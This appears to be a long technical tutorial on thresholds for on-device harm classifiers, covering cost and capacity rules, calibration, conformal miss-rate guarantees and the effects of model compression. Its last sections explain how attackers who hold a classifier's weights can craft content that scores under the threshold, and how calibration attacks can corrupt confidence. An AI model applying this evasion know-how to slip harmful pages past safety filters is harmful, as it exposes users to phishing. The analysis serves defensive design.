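The ranking does have to be good at the top, and AUROC, the pairwise ranking measure from the first section, may not show whether it is. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given share of bad items, AUROC depends only on the fraction of bad items that reviewers would find, averaged over every review budget from 0% to 100%. It therefore gives a budget of 80% as much weight as one of 0.5%.

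A study compared two ways of finding a language model's wrong answers to maths problems. The first used the model's own probability that its answer was right, and the second used a probe trained on the model's internal activations. For one model and dataset, the AUROCs were too close to establish a difference, but when reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the probe's advantage at that 5% limit ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 points. The probe ranked errors less well on a dataset it had not been trained on. A provider choosing between two compressed classifiers should therefore compare how many harmful items each puts in its top 0.5%, using data that resemble real traffic.

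When scores are tied, there may be no threshold that gives a rate of 0.5%. In the earlier 8-bit example, the rate jumped from 0.3% to 0.7%. Gulati and Wunder fill the remaining places at random from the tied items. A phone could do the same in that example by giving each page that scores 2/256 a 50% chance of being escalated.

### When the two rules disagree

The table shows a day of made-up traffic with calibrated scores. The losses prevented equal the number of harmful items times 45, and the cost of escalating equals the number of items times 0.5.

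| Harm score | Items | Harmful items | Losses prevented by escalating | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 8,000 | 5,600 | 252,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.03 to 0.25 | 42,000 | 2,900 | 130,500 | 21,000 |
| 0.011 to 0.03 | 70,000 | 1,400 | 63,000 | 35,000 |
| Below 0.011 | 9,880,000 | 100 | 4,500 | 4,940,000 |

The cost rule gives a threshold of 0.011 and 120,000 escalations. The capacity rule gives a threshold of 0.03 and 50,000 escalations. The provider can handle only 50,000 escalations, so it has to use 0.03 and misses the 1,260 harmful items that the server would have caught in the score band just below that threshold.

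The gap between the thresholds shows the value of additional review capacity. Reviewing an item that scores just under 0.03 prevents about 0.03 × 45 = 1.35 in losses, so the provider should add reviews if each costs less than that. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under mild conditions, any cap on the share of items escalated leads to the same decisions as some cost per escalation. Here the cap of 50,000 has the same effect as raising that cost from 0.5 to 1.35.

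If the provider could review 200,000 items, it should still stop at 120,000, because reviewing the next items would cost more than it saves. It could use some of the spare capacity for random audits, which a later section covers. With calibrated scores, the provider should therefore use the higher of the cost-based and capacity-based thresholds.

Miscalibration can hide the disagreement. Suppose compression lowers every logit by 1. A page with a 3% chance of being harmful then scores about 0.011, so a threshold of 0.011 escalates about 50,000 items instead of 120,000. The reviewers' workload looks manageable, but it doesn't show that the device is no longer sending 1,400 harmful items. The provider can check for this by looking at the server's verdicts on items that score just above the threshold. If the scores are calibrated, about 1.1% of these items are harmful, and a server that catches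 90% of harmful items should confirm about 1% of the items it checks there. A confirmation rate near 3% would mean that the scores are too low.

A service with both a server model and human reviewers can use a different rule for each. The cost rule suits the server model because server capacity is fairly easy to buy, but the rule for human review should be based on capacity because the number of trained reviewers is fixed in the short run. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling products in online shops that separates the two decisions in this way. The system tunes its cut-off for human review to fit the review budget, then uses a threshold on the expected reduction in errors to choose between a cheap model and a more expensive one.

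Neither rule limits the miss rate. A threshold of 0.011 only means that each passing item has less than a 1.1% chance of being harmful. If 0.1% of all items are harmful, a useless model that scored everything at 0.001 would meet that condition while missing every harmful item. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) instead derives the thresholds from a target error rate, using methods that the next section explains.

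### Two cut points and three tiers

With one threshold, the phone treats a page that scores 0.02 the same as one that scores 0.9. A second threshold lets it hold the more suspicious page until the server replies. Suppose the catch rate of 0.9 allows for users who type in a password before the verdict arrives, and holding the page raises the rate to 0.98. Holding then prevents a further p × 50 × 0.08 = 4p in losses. If the delay counts as a loss of 1 to the user, holding is worthwhile when p is above 0.25.

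| Tier | Harm score | Treatment | Items per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Below 0.011 | The page loads and the phone sends nothing | 9,880,000 |
| Send | 0.011 to 0.25 | The page loads while the server checks it | 112,000 |
| Hold | 0.25 or more | The page stays blank or locked until the server replies | 8,000 |

If the server can take only 50,000 items, the lower cut point moves to 0.03 and the upper one doesn't change. Of the 8,000 held pages, 2,400 are harmless, so the delay has to be short. The provider also has to decide what happens when the server doesn't reply, for example because the phone is offline. One option is to show a mild warning after a few seconds.

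Some systems have a top tier in which the small model acts alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each prompt using Gemini's activations. The system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, treats those above an upper threshold as attacks, and sends the rest to a second language model to judge. The probe runs on Google's servers, but the same rule could work on a phone.

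When the second model judged about 8% of the prompts, the probe and the second model together had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. A setting that sent fewer prompts to the second model still had a lower error than the second model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running it on every prompt. Sending more prompts to the second model than the best setting did increased the error, because the second model got some prompts wrong that the probe had judged correctly.

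Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's decision threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates rather than individual errors, each miss can still count more than each false alarm when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 999 times as many errors as a miss rate of 1%, so each miss would count about 100 times as much as each false alarm.

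The middle tier should cover the scores for which a second opinion is most useful. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) assumes calibrated scores, perfect reviewers and equal costs for both kinds of error. Without a review, the system makes the decision more likely to be correct, and for an item with score p it is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). This probability is highest at p = 0.5, so a limited review budget should go to the items with scores closest to 0.5. With unequal costs, the centre of the middle tier is the score at which blocking and passing have equal expected costs. If a miss costs 50 and a wrong block costs 20, that score is 20/70, or about 0.29.

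In their simulations, the first reviews improved results the most. They also applied the method to a real record-matching system and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of the pairs reviewed. They had no correct answers to check this estimate against. The calculation assumes that the system's probabilities are right, so an overconfident model would also get an excellent estimate.

Thresholds in a chain also affect one another. In *AutoRelAnnotator*, Rokon, Desai and colleagues describe a Walmart system in which three models of increasing size judge how well products match searches. With confidence thresholds of 0.92, 0.98 and 0.90, the cascade was 88.9% accurate and cost 46.8% less than running the largest model on everything. Lowering the thresholds to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 raised accuracy to 89.1% and savings to 50.1%. They found that a threshold as high as 0.98 makes the middle model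 useless, because it still runs but its answer is rarely used.

Their results also show when calibration can improve the choice of items. At the same cost, the cascade was 88.2% accurate with raw confidence and 88.5% with any of four ordinary corrections, even though their ECE ranged from 0.010 to 0.040. Fitting a separate isotonic curve for each predicted class raised accuracy to 89.1%. Separate curves can change the order of items within one model's queue, which a single increasing curve can't do. For example, if a provider's compressed model gives inflated scores in French, the provider could fit a correction for each language so that French pages no longer take up too many places in the queue.

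### When low confidence is the wrong signal

The cost rule assumes that the server has the same catch rate for every harmful item. Jitkrittum and colleagues examined the corresponding assumption in cascades that escalate low-confidence items. They proved that the best rule is to escalate an item x when

P(large model is right on x) − P(small model is right on x) > c

where c is the cost of using the large model. The small model's confidence estimates only the second of these probabilities. Suppose the small model has a 50% chance of being right on one picture and the large model has 55%, while on another picture their chances are 70% and 95%. A confidence threshold sends the first picture before the second, although the second gains five times as much.

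Confidence is sufficient when it puts items in the same order as the difference between the two probabilities. This happens, for instance, if the large model is equally reliable on everything. Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three situations in which it can fail:

- The large model is a specialist. They paired a small general image classifier with a larger one trained on all the dog pictures in a collection but only a few of the others. Confidence-based escalation sent it many pictures of other things, which it classified badly.
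- Some labels are wrong. When they gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of 100 classes, the small model was unsure about those classes, but the large model did no better on them.
- The mix of items changes. They trained both models on data in which some classes were rare, then tested them on equal numbers from every class. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, and the small model's confidence did not fully reflect this.

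When both models were generalists trained on clean, representative data, confidence did about as well as the alternatives.

To fix this, they train a very small extra network that uses the small model's probabilities to predict how much the large model would improve the answer, without running the large model on new items. The network did better than confidence in all three situations. But when the large model's training data included 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and one version of the network overfit, doing well on its training data but poorly on new pictures.

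*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) reports a broader test of nine ways of scoring an answer, using eight language models and five benchmarks. Scores trained to predict the gain from escalating produced the best two-model cascades on three benchmarks, while a simple, untrained measure of confidence did best on the other two. Predicting the gain is therefore worth trying, but worth using only if it beats the simple confidence measure on the provider's held-out data.

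Bouchard also found that adding a second model raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model at the same budget, while allowing three or more models added at most another 0.43 points and usually nothing. Simulations suggested why. A third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the confidence score was very accurate and reflected only the current model's errors. When the score also reflected how hard a question was for every model, the benefit disappeared, because the later models also got many of the escalated questions wrong. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its cascade did best when it escalated 20% to 30% of items for some kinds of error, and none for one kind.

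Choosing pages to escalate by their harm scores can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the server catches 90% of scams in English but only 10% in a language it was barely trained on. Escalating an English page with a harm score of 0.02 prevents 0.02 × 50 × 0.9 = 0.9 in losses, which is more than the cost of 0.5. Escalating a page in the other language with a score of 0.05 prevents only 0.25. The second page isn't worth escalating, even though it is more likely to be harmful, at least until the provider improves the server model or finds a reviewer who reads the language.

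Differences in severity matter too. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ranked answers by the risk of an error times its severity and the chance of fixing it, divided by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 20%. Their ranking left almost the same share of wrong answers unreviewed as ranking by risk alone (60.0% against 60.5%), but it reduced the share still wrong after repairs from 88.1% to 71.6%. They created the errors themselves and decided how fixable each type was, so the gain in practice could be much smaller. Their ranking also left every error of one hard-to-fix type unreviewed. A filter using this ranking could leave a whole category of harm unreviewed because its server was bad at recognising it.

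### Gatekeeper

Instead of changing the escalation rule, a provider can retrain the small model so that its confidence is a better guide to its errors. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, do this with a training loss called Gatekeeper:

L = α × L_correct + (1 − α) × L_incorrect

L_correct is the usual cross-entropy, counted only for examples the model currently gets right, and reducing it makes those answers more confident. L_incorrect measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal for every class on examples it gets wrong, so reducing it makes wrong answers less confident. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls the balance between the two terms.

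With a low α, the small model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, but its accuracy fell. Rabanser and colleagues describe the model as unlearning the harder examples and concentrating on the easier ones. With a high α, the model kept its accuracy or gained a little, but escalation improved less. Instructing a language model to express low confidence when unsure did not reliably help.

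They measured how much of the possible improvement over random escalation a cascade achieves. A score of 0 is no better than random, and a score of 1 means the cascade escalates the small model's mistakes first. They report gains over the original model of "0.72x" and "2x" on two image datasets, and "7x" and "10x" on two science-question datasets. The first figure presumably means a 72% increase, since multiplying by 0.72 would be a loss.

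This measure can rise while the whole system gets worse. Suppose the small model is 80% accurate, the large one is 90% accurate, and the cascade escalates 20% of items. Random escalation gives 82% accuracy and perfect escalation gives 90%, so a cascade that achieves 50% of the possible improvement over random escalation is 86% accurate. If retraining cuts the small model's accuracy to 70% but raises the share of possible improvement achieved to 80%, the cascade is only about 81% accurate. A provider should therefore choose the α that gives the whole system the highest accuracy at the escalation rate the provider can support.

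Gatekeeper also doesn't teach the small model where the large one does better. Rabanser and colleagues assume the small model makes all of the large model's mistakes and some of its own, which rules out the specialist problem. They compared Gatekeeper mainly with a single untuned model.

Gatekeeper could suit a harm filter with a low threshold. If the model gives a phishing page a score of 0.001, L_incorrect pulls the score towards equal probabilities, which with two classes means 0.5, far above a threshold of 0.011. A harmless page with a score of 0.9 would also move towards 0.5, so the server would still receive it. But a score near 0.5 would then partly reflect the model's tendency to be wrong about such pages, and it might no longer match the frequency of harm. The provider would have to compress the retrained model and fit its probabilities again before using the cost rule.

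## Bounding missed cases with conformal prediction

A provider that wants to miss no more than 1% of phishing pages needs a threshold derived from that target. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for setting thresholds with a known error rate. It works with uncalibrated scores and even with a poor classifier, although a poor one will send many more harmless pages to the server.

### The rule for a harm score

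Let α be the highest miss rate the provider will accept. The provider then takes four steps:

1. Collect n harmful items that played no part in training, compressing or correcting the model.
2. Score them with the finished model and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = floor(α(n + 1)), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number.
4. Make the k-th smallest score the threshold, and escalate every item that scores at or above it.

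With n = 999 and α = 1%, α(n + 1) = 10, so k is 10. If the ninth smallest score is 0.0031 and the tenth is 0.0036, the threshold is 0.0036. Nine of the 999 calibration items (0.90%) score below it. The rule keeps this share slightly under 1% because the provider chose the threshold using these items, so it fits them slightly better than new ones.

The rule doesn't use harmless items, so it doesn't depend on the share of harmful items in real traffic, and the provider can skip the Bayes correction that the cost rule needs. But the rule also doesn't limit the escalation rate. If 2% of harmless pages score 0.0036 or more, that 2% goes to the server.

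The provider can set the upper cut point of a three-tier system in the same way, using harmless items. With 9,999 harmless calibration pages and a limit of 0.1%, k is again 10, so the phone holds only pages that score higher than the tenth-highest-scoring harmless calibration page. On average, it holds at most 0.1% of harmless pages.

### Proof by ranks

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that reordering the new harmful item and the calibration items would not change their joint distribution. Drawing all of them at random from the same traffic satisfies this assumption.

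The new item and the n calibration items make n + 1 items in total. An item counts as "low" if at most k − 1 of the others score at or below it. The filter misses the new item only if it scores below the k-th smallest calibration score, which makes it low. At most k items can be low, because the highest-scoring low item has at most k − 1 others at or below it, and these include all the other low items. Under exchangeability, the new item is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 items, so the chance that it is low is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α. In the example, this bound is 10/1,000, or 1%.

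Tied scores can only reduce the miss rate, but they can greatly increase the escalation rate. If an 8-bit output rounds the scores of ten or more of the 999 harmful items to zero, the threshold is zero and the phone escalates every item. The provider can usually avoid this by applying the rule to the logits instead.

A new scam campaign violates the assumption. Suppose 10% of harmful pages come from a new campaign, and the filter misses half of those because they score below the threshold, while still missing 1% of the other harmful pages. The overall miss rate is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1%, or 5.9%. An attacker who designs a page to score low also violates the assumption, as the next section explains.

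### How the miss rate varies between calibration sets

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the provider could have collected. Each set gives a different threshold, and the provider ships only one. If scores have no ties, the miss rate of the shipped threshold follows a beta distribution, Beta(k, n + 1 − k), for any model. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the tail determines how often a provider gets a calibration set whose threshold misses well over 1% of cases.

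The table gives the spread for four cases.

| Target miss rate | Harmful items | k | Range of the middle 90% of miss rates | Chance of a miss rate over 1.5 times the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 0.05% to 3.0% | 22% |
| 1% | 999 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.6% | 7% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 | 0.005% to 0.3% | 22% |

A widely used tutorial, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), concludes that about 1,000 calibration items are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for a target error rate of 10%, but less so for the lower rates a harm filter needs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the error rate across calibration sets as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the target rate and n is the number of calibration items. With about 1,000 items,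 the standard deviation is a tenth of the target when the target is 10%, a third of it at 1%, and as large as the target at 0.1%.

A target of 0.1% also needs at least 999 harmful items for the rule to work. With 500, even a threshold at the lowest harmful score would miss a new item with probability 1/501, or about 0.2%. The formula gives k = 0, and the only way to guarantee the target is to escalate everything. With exactly 999, k is 1, so a single item sets the threshold. If that item is a recipe blog mislabelled as phishing and it scores 0.0001, the phone will escalate almost every page.

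Rounding k down can also make the threshold stricter than the provider intended. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the size of this effect. With 198 harmful items and a target of 1%, k is 1 and the average miss rate is 0.5%. One more harmful item raises k to 2 and the average to exactly 1%, which lets the provider escalate fewer pages.

A provider can also limit the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a miss rate above the target. With 999 items and k = 10, the true miss rate exceeds 1% about 46% of the time. Using the fifth smallest score instead cuts that chance to about 3% and the average miss rate to 0.5%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the smallest sample size that allows this kind of guarantee as log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up, where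 α is the limit on the miss rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For δ = 5%, the provider needs 299 harmful items for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

The two guarantees also led to different results in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, where a model outlined tumours in medical images. The aim was to keep a measure of missed tumour tissue below a limit for at least 80% of calibration sets. A method with a high-probability guarantee achieved this, but one with only an average guarantee did not.

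Collecting enough harmful items is harder than calculating the threshold from them. At the earlier rate of 100 phishing visits per million, a random sample needs about 10 million visits to yield 999 harmful ones. Providers are more likely to use known phishing pages, which may score higher than undiscovered ones. If all the known pages came from earlier escalations, none scored below the old threshold, so the rule can't produce a lower one, however many pages the phone is missing.

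### What compression changes

The proof doesn't depend on how the model produces its scores, so the guarantee holds for a quantized, pruned or distilled model, provided that the calibration scores come from the build that ships. The guarantee doesn't cover a threshold carried over from the original model. Compression can also mean that more cases must be escalated to meet the guarantee.

Suppose the logits of harmful and harmless pages each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 5 apart. The table compares two ways compression might change the logits, ignoring variation between calibration sets.

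| Model | Threshold | Harmful pages missed | Harmless pages escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fitted to the original | 1% | 0.37% |
| All logits 0.5 lower | carried over | 3.4% | 0.08% |
| All logits 0.5 lower | recomputed | 1% | 0.37% |
| Only harmful logits 0.5 lower | carried over | 3.4% | 0.37% |
| Only harmful logits 0.5 lower | recomputed | 1% | 1.5% |

Recomputing the threshold fully corrects for compression that shifts every logit equally. But if compression brings the scores of harmful and harmless pages closer together, recomputing restores the miss rate and sends four times as many harmless pages to the server. If the provider kept the old threshold, the escalation rate would barely change, so the provider might not notice the extra misses.

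Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, measured this effect in text classifiers. Their models returned prediction sets, which are lists of labels that contain the right one with a chosen probability, here 90%. Longer lists are less useful, just as a filter is less useful when it escalates more cases. On a task with 14 categories, removing half the weights of RoBERTa-base lowered its accuracy from 96.3% to 93.4%. With a recomputed threshold, the lists still contained the right label 90% of the time, but their average length grew from 1.43 labels to 2.31. Half-pruned versions of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B needed lists of 10 or 11 labels, which ruled out only three or four of the 14.

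They also changed the pruning to give extra protection to weights whose removal would change the conformal scores most. This shortened the average list to 1.88 labels for RoBERTa. For Qwen pruned with SparseGPT, the average fell from 10.1 labels to 8.6, or to 7.8 when the method concentrated on labels near the threshold. Simpler pruning methods that use training gradients achieved much of the same gain, so the conformal part may add less than these figures suggest.

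The proof requires the provider to fix the model before using the calibration set. If engineers also tuned the quantizer on the same 999 phishing pages, the compressed model might score those pages higher than new ones, and the threshold would be too high. The same problem arises if they try several compressed builds on the calibration set and ship the one with the fewest escalations. Shihab and colleagues therefore keep separate data for pruning, choosing between models, setting the threshold and testing, and they recompute the threshold after any change to the model or its temperature.

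Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, tested what happens when a system keeps its old threshold. In their system, several sites score possible answers to a question and send rounded scores to a central hub. They prove that the full guarantee holds if the calibration scores are rounded the same way as the new ones. If the threshold comes from unrounded scores, the guarantee can weaken, but only up to a limit that shrinks as the number of bits grows.

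With a target of 90%, keeping the old threshold reduced the share of lists containing the right answer by 0.1 percentage points at 8 bits, 0.7 at 4 bits and 1.7 at 3 bits. The 8-bit change was too small to distinguish from zero. A compressed classifier's losses would probably be larger, because Dubey and Huo rounded only the final scores and added random offsets so that the errors averaged zero. Compressing a model's weights can lower all harmful scores together, which their limit doesn't cover.

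### Guarantees for groups and single pages

The 1% is also an average over every kind of harmful page. Suppose 90% of phishing pages are in English, and the filter misses 0.5% of those and 5.5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 1.0%, which meets the guarantee, but speakers of other languages face eleven times the risk.

To limit the miss rate in each language, the provider can apply the rule separately to each language's harmful pages and ship a threshold for each. Every language then needs its own calibration set. With 20 languages, a target of 1% requires at least 1,980 harmful pages in total, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 19,980.

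The phone can usually detect a page's language, but it can't identify the type of scam before deciding whether to escalate. The provider can instead calculate a threshold for each type and use the lowest one for every page. This keeps the average miss rate for each type within the limit, but the hardest type to detect then determines the escalation rate for all pages.

The 1% guarantee applies to a harmful page drawn at random, and an equally strong guarantee for every single page is not possible. Once the provider has fixed the model and threshold, a page that scores below the threshold gets through every time. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an error rate for every input unless its prediction sets are trivial, such as a list of all the labels.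 They therefore measure the device's answers against those of a larger model in the cloud.

### Edge-cloud conformal alignment

In Huang and colleagues' method, the device produces a list of possible labels for each input. A list is acceptable if the cloud model gives the labels on it a total probability of at least 80%. The method decides which lists to trust without running the cloud model on those inputs:

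1. Before deployment, run both models on sample inputs and record the total probability that the cloud model gives each of the device's lists.
2. Train a small predictor to estimate this total from the probability that the device gives its own list. Huang and colleagues used 200 inputs for training and kept 500 others for validation.
3. Combine a batch of 100 new inputs with the 500 validation inputs, and sort all 600 by the predictor's estimate, lowest first.
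4. Remove inputs one at a time from the low end, each time estimating the share of unacceptable lists among the new inputs that remain.
5. Stop when the estimate falls to a chosen limit δ. The device handles the new inputs that remain, and the cloud handles the ones removed.

The estimate in step 4 is

(100/501) × (1 + unacceptable validation lists remaining) ÷ (new inputs remaining)

Suppose δ is 0.25. If 60 new inputs and 80 unacceptable validation lists remain, the estimate is 0.27 and the removals continue. When 55 new inputs and 67 unacceptable validation lists remain, the estimate is 0.247 and the removals stop. The device handles those 55 inputs and sends the other 45 to the cloud.

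If the sample inputs and new inputs are exchangeable, the expected share of unacceptable lists among those the device handles is at most δ. The proof uses the ratio of the number of unacceptable new lists to one plus the number of unacceptable validation lists. The expected value of this ratio starts at no more than 100/501 and can't increase as removals continue. Together with the stopping rule, this gives the limit δ.

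Huang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks and compared it with a common rule that sends an input to the cloud when the device's confidence is below 1 − δ.

| Task | Device model | Cloud model | Did the confidence rule meet the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 classes | Standard image network | Bayesian version of the same network | No |
| 24 types of radio signal | 15,000 parameters | 277,000 parameters | No |
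| Multiple-choice questions on telecoms | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | Yes |

The conformal method met the target on all three tasks. The device models for photographs and radio signals were overconfident, so the confidence rule kept too many inputs on the device. The model for telecoms questions was underconfident, so the rule sent more questions to the cloud than necessary. With a target of 75% acceptable lists, the conformal method cut the share sent to the cloud by about 60% compared with the confidence rule, while the lists grew by 20%. On every task, the share sent to the cloud rose with stricter targets and fell with longer lists.

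The guarantee is relative to the cloud model's probabilities, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that the cloud model makes too. It also limits errors as a share of everything the device handles. When harm is rare, a phone could label every page harmless and still stay within the limit, which is the same weakness the cost rule has.

A provider can also use the cloud model as the reference for the one-sided rule. It would run the cloud model on a random sample of pages and calibrate the threshold on those the model classifies as harmful. The threshold would then limit the share of such pages that the phone fails to send. This requires no human labelling, but harmful pages that the cloud model wrongly classifies as harmless would not count as misses.

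### Testing whether quantization changed the answer

Conformal methods can also check a compressed model against its original. Zhou and colleagues found that quantizing search models often changes their top result. In September 2026, they published a test that detects which results are safe to trust. On the device, the test needs only the quantized model's scores.

The provider first runs the original and quantized models on unlabelled queries. For each query, it takes the quantized model's top result and calculates how far rounding moved that result's score relative to each other result's score. The largest movement in the top result's favour is S. Suppose the original model scores document A at 0.70 and document B at 0.66, and the quantized model scores them at 0.67 and 0.69. Rounding raised B, the quantized model's top result, by 0.03 and lowered A by 0.03, so S is 0.06 if these are the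 only two documents.

The provider sorts the values of S from n queries and stores the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. (The paper says "largest", but the guarantee requires the smallest.) The device then trusts a result only if its lead over the runner-up is at least the stored value.

This works because a new winner must have overtaken the old one. In the example, B started 0.04 behind A and finished 0.02 ahead, so rounding moved it by 0.06 relative to A. Whenever the top result changes, S is larger than the new winner's final lead. If the device trusts a changed result, S must also be larger than the stored value, and by the rank argument this happens with probability at most α.

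Zhou and colleagues tested this on models with 4-bit weights, using α = 10%:

| Task | Share of answers trusted | Share of trusted answers that had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ViT-B/16) | 85.2% | 1.47% |
| Text search (Qwen3) | 11.3% | 0% |
| Finding images from captions (CLIP ViT-L/14) | 15.7% | 0% |
| Finding images from captions (CLIP ViT-B/32) | 1.5% | 0% |

The test is useful for classifiers, but it rejects most search results because their leads are so narrow. Confidence is a weaker basis for the same decision. With the same α, a test based on the classifier's confidence accepted 74.4% of the classifier's answers.

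α limits the probability, over all queries, that the device trusts an answer that has changed. For text search, the device trusts only 11.3% of answers, so a 10% limit would allow up to 88% of the trusted answers to have changed. None had changed in the experiment, but the guarantee alone does not ensure that.

A harm filter compares one score with a threshold, so checking it against the original model is simpler. The provider can collect 999 pages that the original model would escalate, score them with the compressed model and use the tenth smallest score as the new threshold. The compressed model will then miss, on average, at most 1% of the pages that the original would escalate. This method needs no labels, but harmful pages that the original model misses may still get through.

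## Whether an attacker with the weights can stay under the threshold

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can usually alter harmful content to score below a fixed threshold, provided that small changes leave it just as harmful. Researchers have done this to both of Chrome's phishing classifiers. Lowering the threshold forces the attacker to make larger changes, but it also sends more harmless items to the server, and the number of these extra escalations tends to grow much faster than the difficulty of the attack.

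### Senders and device owners

A sender, such as a phisher, controls the content that the classifier scores on other people's devices, but not the software that checks it. A device owner who wants to see or share harmful material may be able to switch the check off or use an app that doesn't have one. In that case the classifier never runs, so no threshold can stop the owner.

In phishing, the device owner is the intended victim and wants the check to work, so the sender has to get past it. When an app scans pictures before sending them, the sender owns the device, so altering the picture is only one way around the check.

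Liang, Su and colleagues explain in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016) that attackers can probe a server-side classifier only by submitting items and watching the responses, whereas they can take apart one that runs on the device on their own computers. Attackers can then use an altered item that gets past their copy against everyone else who has the same classifier.

### The evasion argument

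The weights, the scoring software and the threshold t are all on the attacker's phone or laptop, so the attacker can score as many drafts as necessary without the provider seeing any of them. A draft that scores below t on the attacker's copy will also score below t on other devices with the same build, apart from small hardware differences, which the attacker can allow for by aiming slightly lower. The threshold therefore stops the attacker only if every version of the content that would still serve the attacker's purpose scores t or more, or if finding a version that scores lower isn't worth the effort.

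If a filter misses 1% of ordinary harmful pages, an attacker who writes 300 unrelated harmful pages has a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), without altering any of them to evade the filter. One phisher's drafts probably resemble each other, which would lower the chance. But an attacker with the weights doesn't have to rely on luck, because they can use them to work out which changes lower a page's score.

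### The smallest change that works

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the size of the change. The logit is z = w·x + b, where x is the list of the item's features, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Changing the features by d changes the logit by w·d, which can't be larger than ‖w‖ × ‖d‖. The bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The smallest change that brings the item down to the threshold is therefore

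‖d‖ = (z − ln(t/(1 − t))) ÷ ‖w‖

The numerator is the item's margin, measured in logits. Suppose a phishing page has a logit of 3 (a score of 0.95) and the weight vector has a length of 10. The last column of the table assumes that the logits of harmless pages are normally distributed with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Threshold | Logit at the threshold | Smallest change | Harmless pages escalated |
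|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.44 | 3.5% |
| 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.59 | 15% |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.76 | 42% |

Moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 makes the attacker's task about 35% harder and sends more than four times as many harmless pages to the server. The difficulty rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the odds. Once the threshold is low, cutting it to a tenth of its value adds only about 2.3 to the required drop in the logit.

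A change of 0.44 would be less noticeable if more features shared it. A colour picture of 48 by 48 pixels contains 6,912 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each number moves by about 0.005, a little more than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Thousands of changes this small can add up to a large drop in the logit if they all lower it.

For a neural network, the formula is only a local approximation, because each feature's effect depends on the values of the others. The true smallest change may be larger or smaller than the formula gives. Attackers also can't change every feature freely, which matters a great deal in some cases.

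### Recalibration leaves the cost unchanged

Correcting the scores doesn't make evasion harder if the provider moves the threshold to match. With a temperature of 2, the example page's logit falls from 3 to 1.5, and the length of the weight vector falls from 10 to 5. The threshold moves from 0.2 to 0.33, which has a logit of −0.69. The smallest change that gets the page under the threshold is (1.5 + 0.69)/5, or 0.44, the same as before. Any correction that keeps the order of the items also leaves this change the same size, because the same items still pass.

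If the provider instead leaves the threshold at 0.2 after the correction, the smallest change rises to 0.58. This gain comes entirely from escalating more items, and the provider could have achieved it by lowering the original threshold. If compression lowers every logit by 0.5 and the provider keeps the old threshold of 0.2, the smallest change falls from 0.44 to 0.39.

### Attacks on confidence

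An attacker can also damage a cascade without changing any of the small model's answers. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, altered images to change a classifier's confidence while keeping its top answer the same. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 network that sorted photographs into 100 classes with 88% accuracy. In these tests they used only the model's outputs, not its weights.

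| Alteration | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Lower the confidence of every answer | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Raise the confidence of every answer | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Lower it for right answers, raise it for wrong ones | 0.502 | 0.606 |

The last row is the worst case for a cascade that escalates when confidence is low, because the device keeps its wrong answers and escalates its right ones. In theory, this kind of attack can raise the ECE to at most 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. At that limit, the confidence is off by 1 for each wrong answer and by 1 − 1/K for each right answer. With two classes and an accuracy of 0.88, the limit is 0.56.

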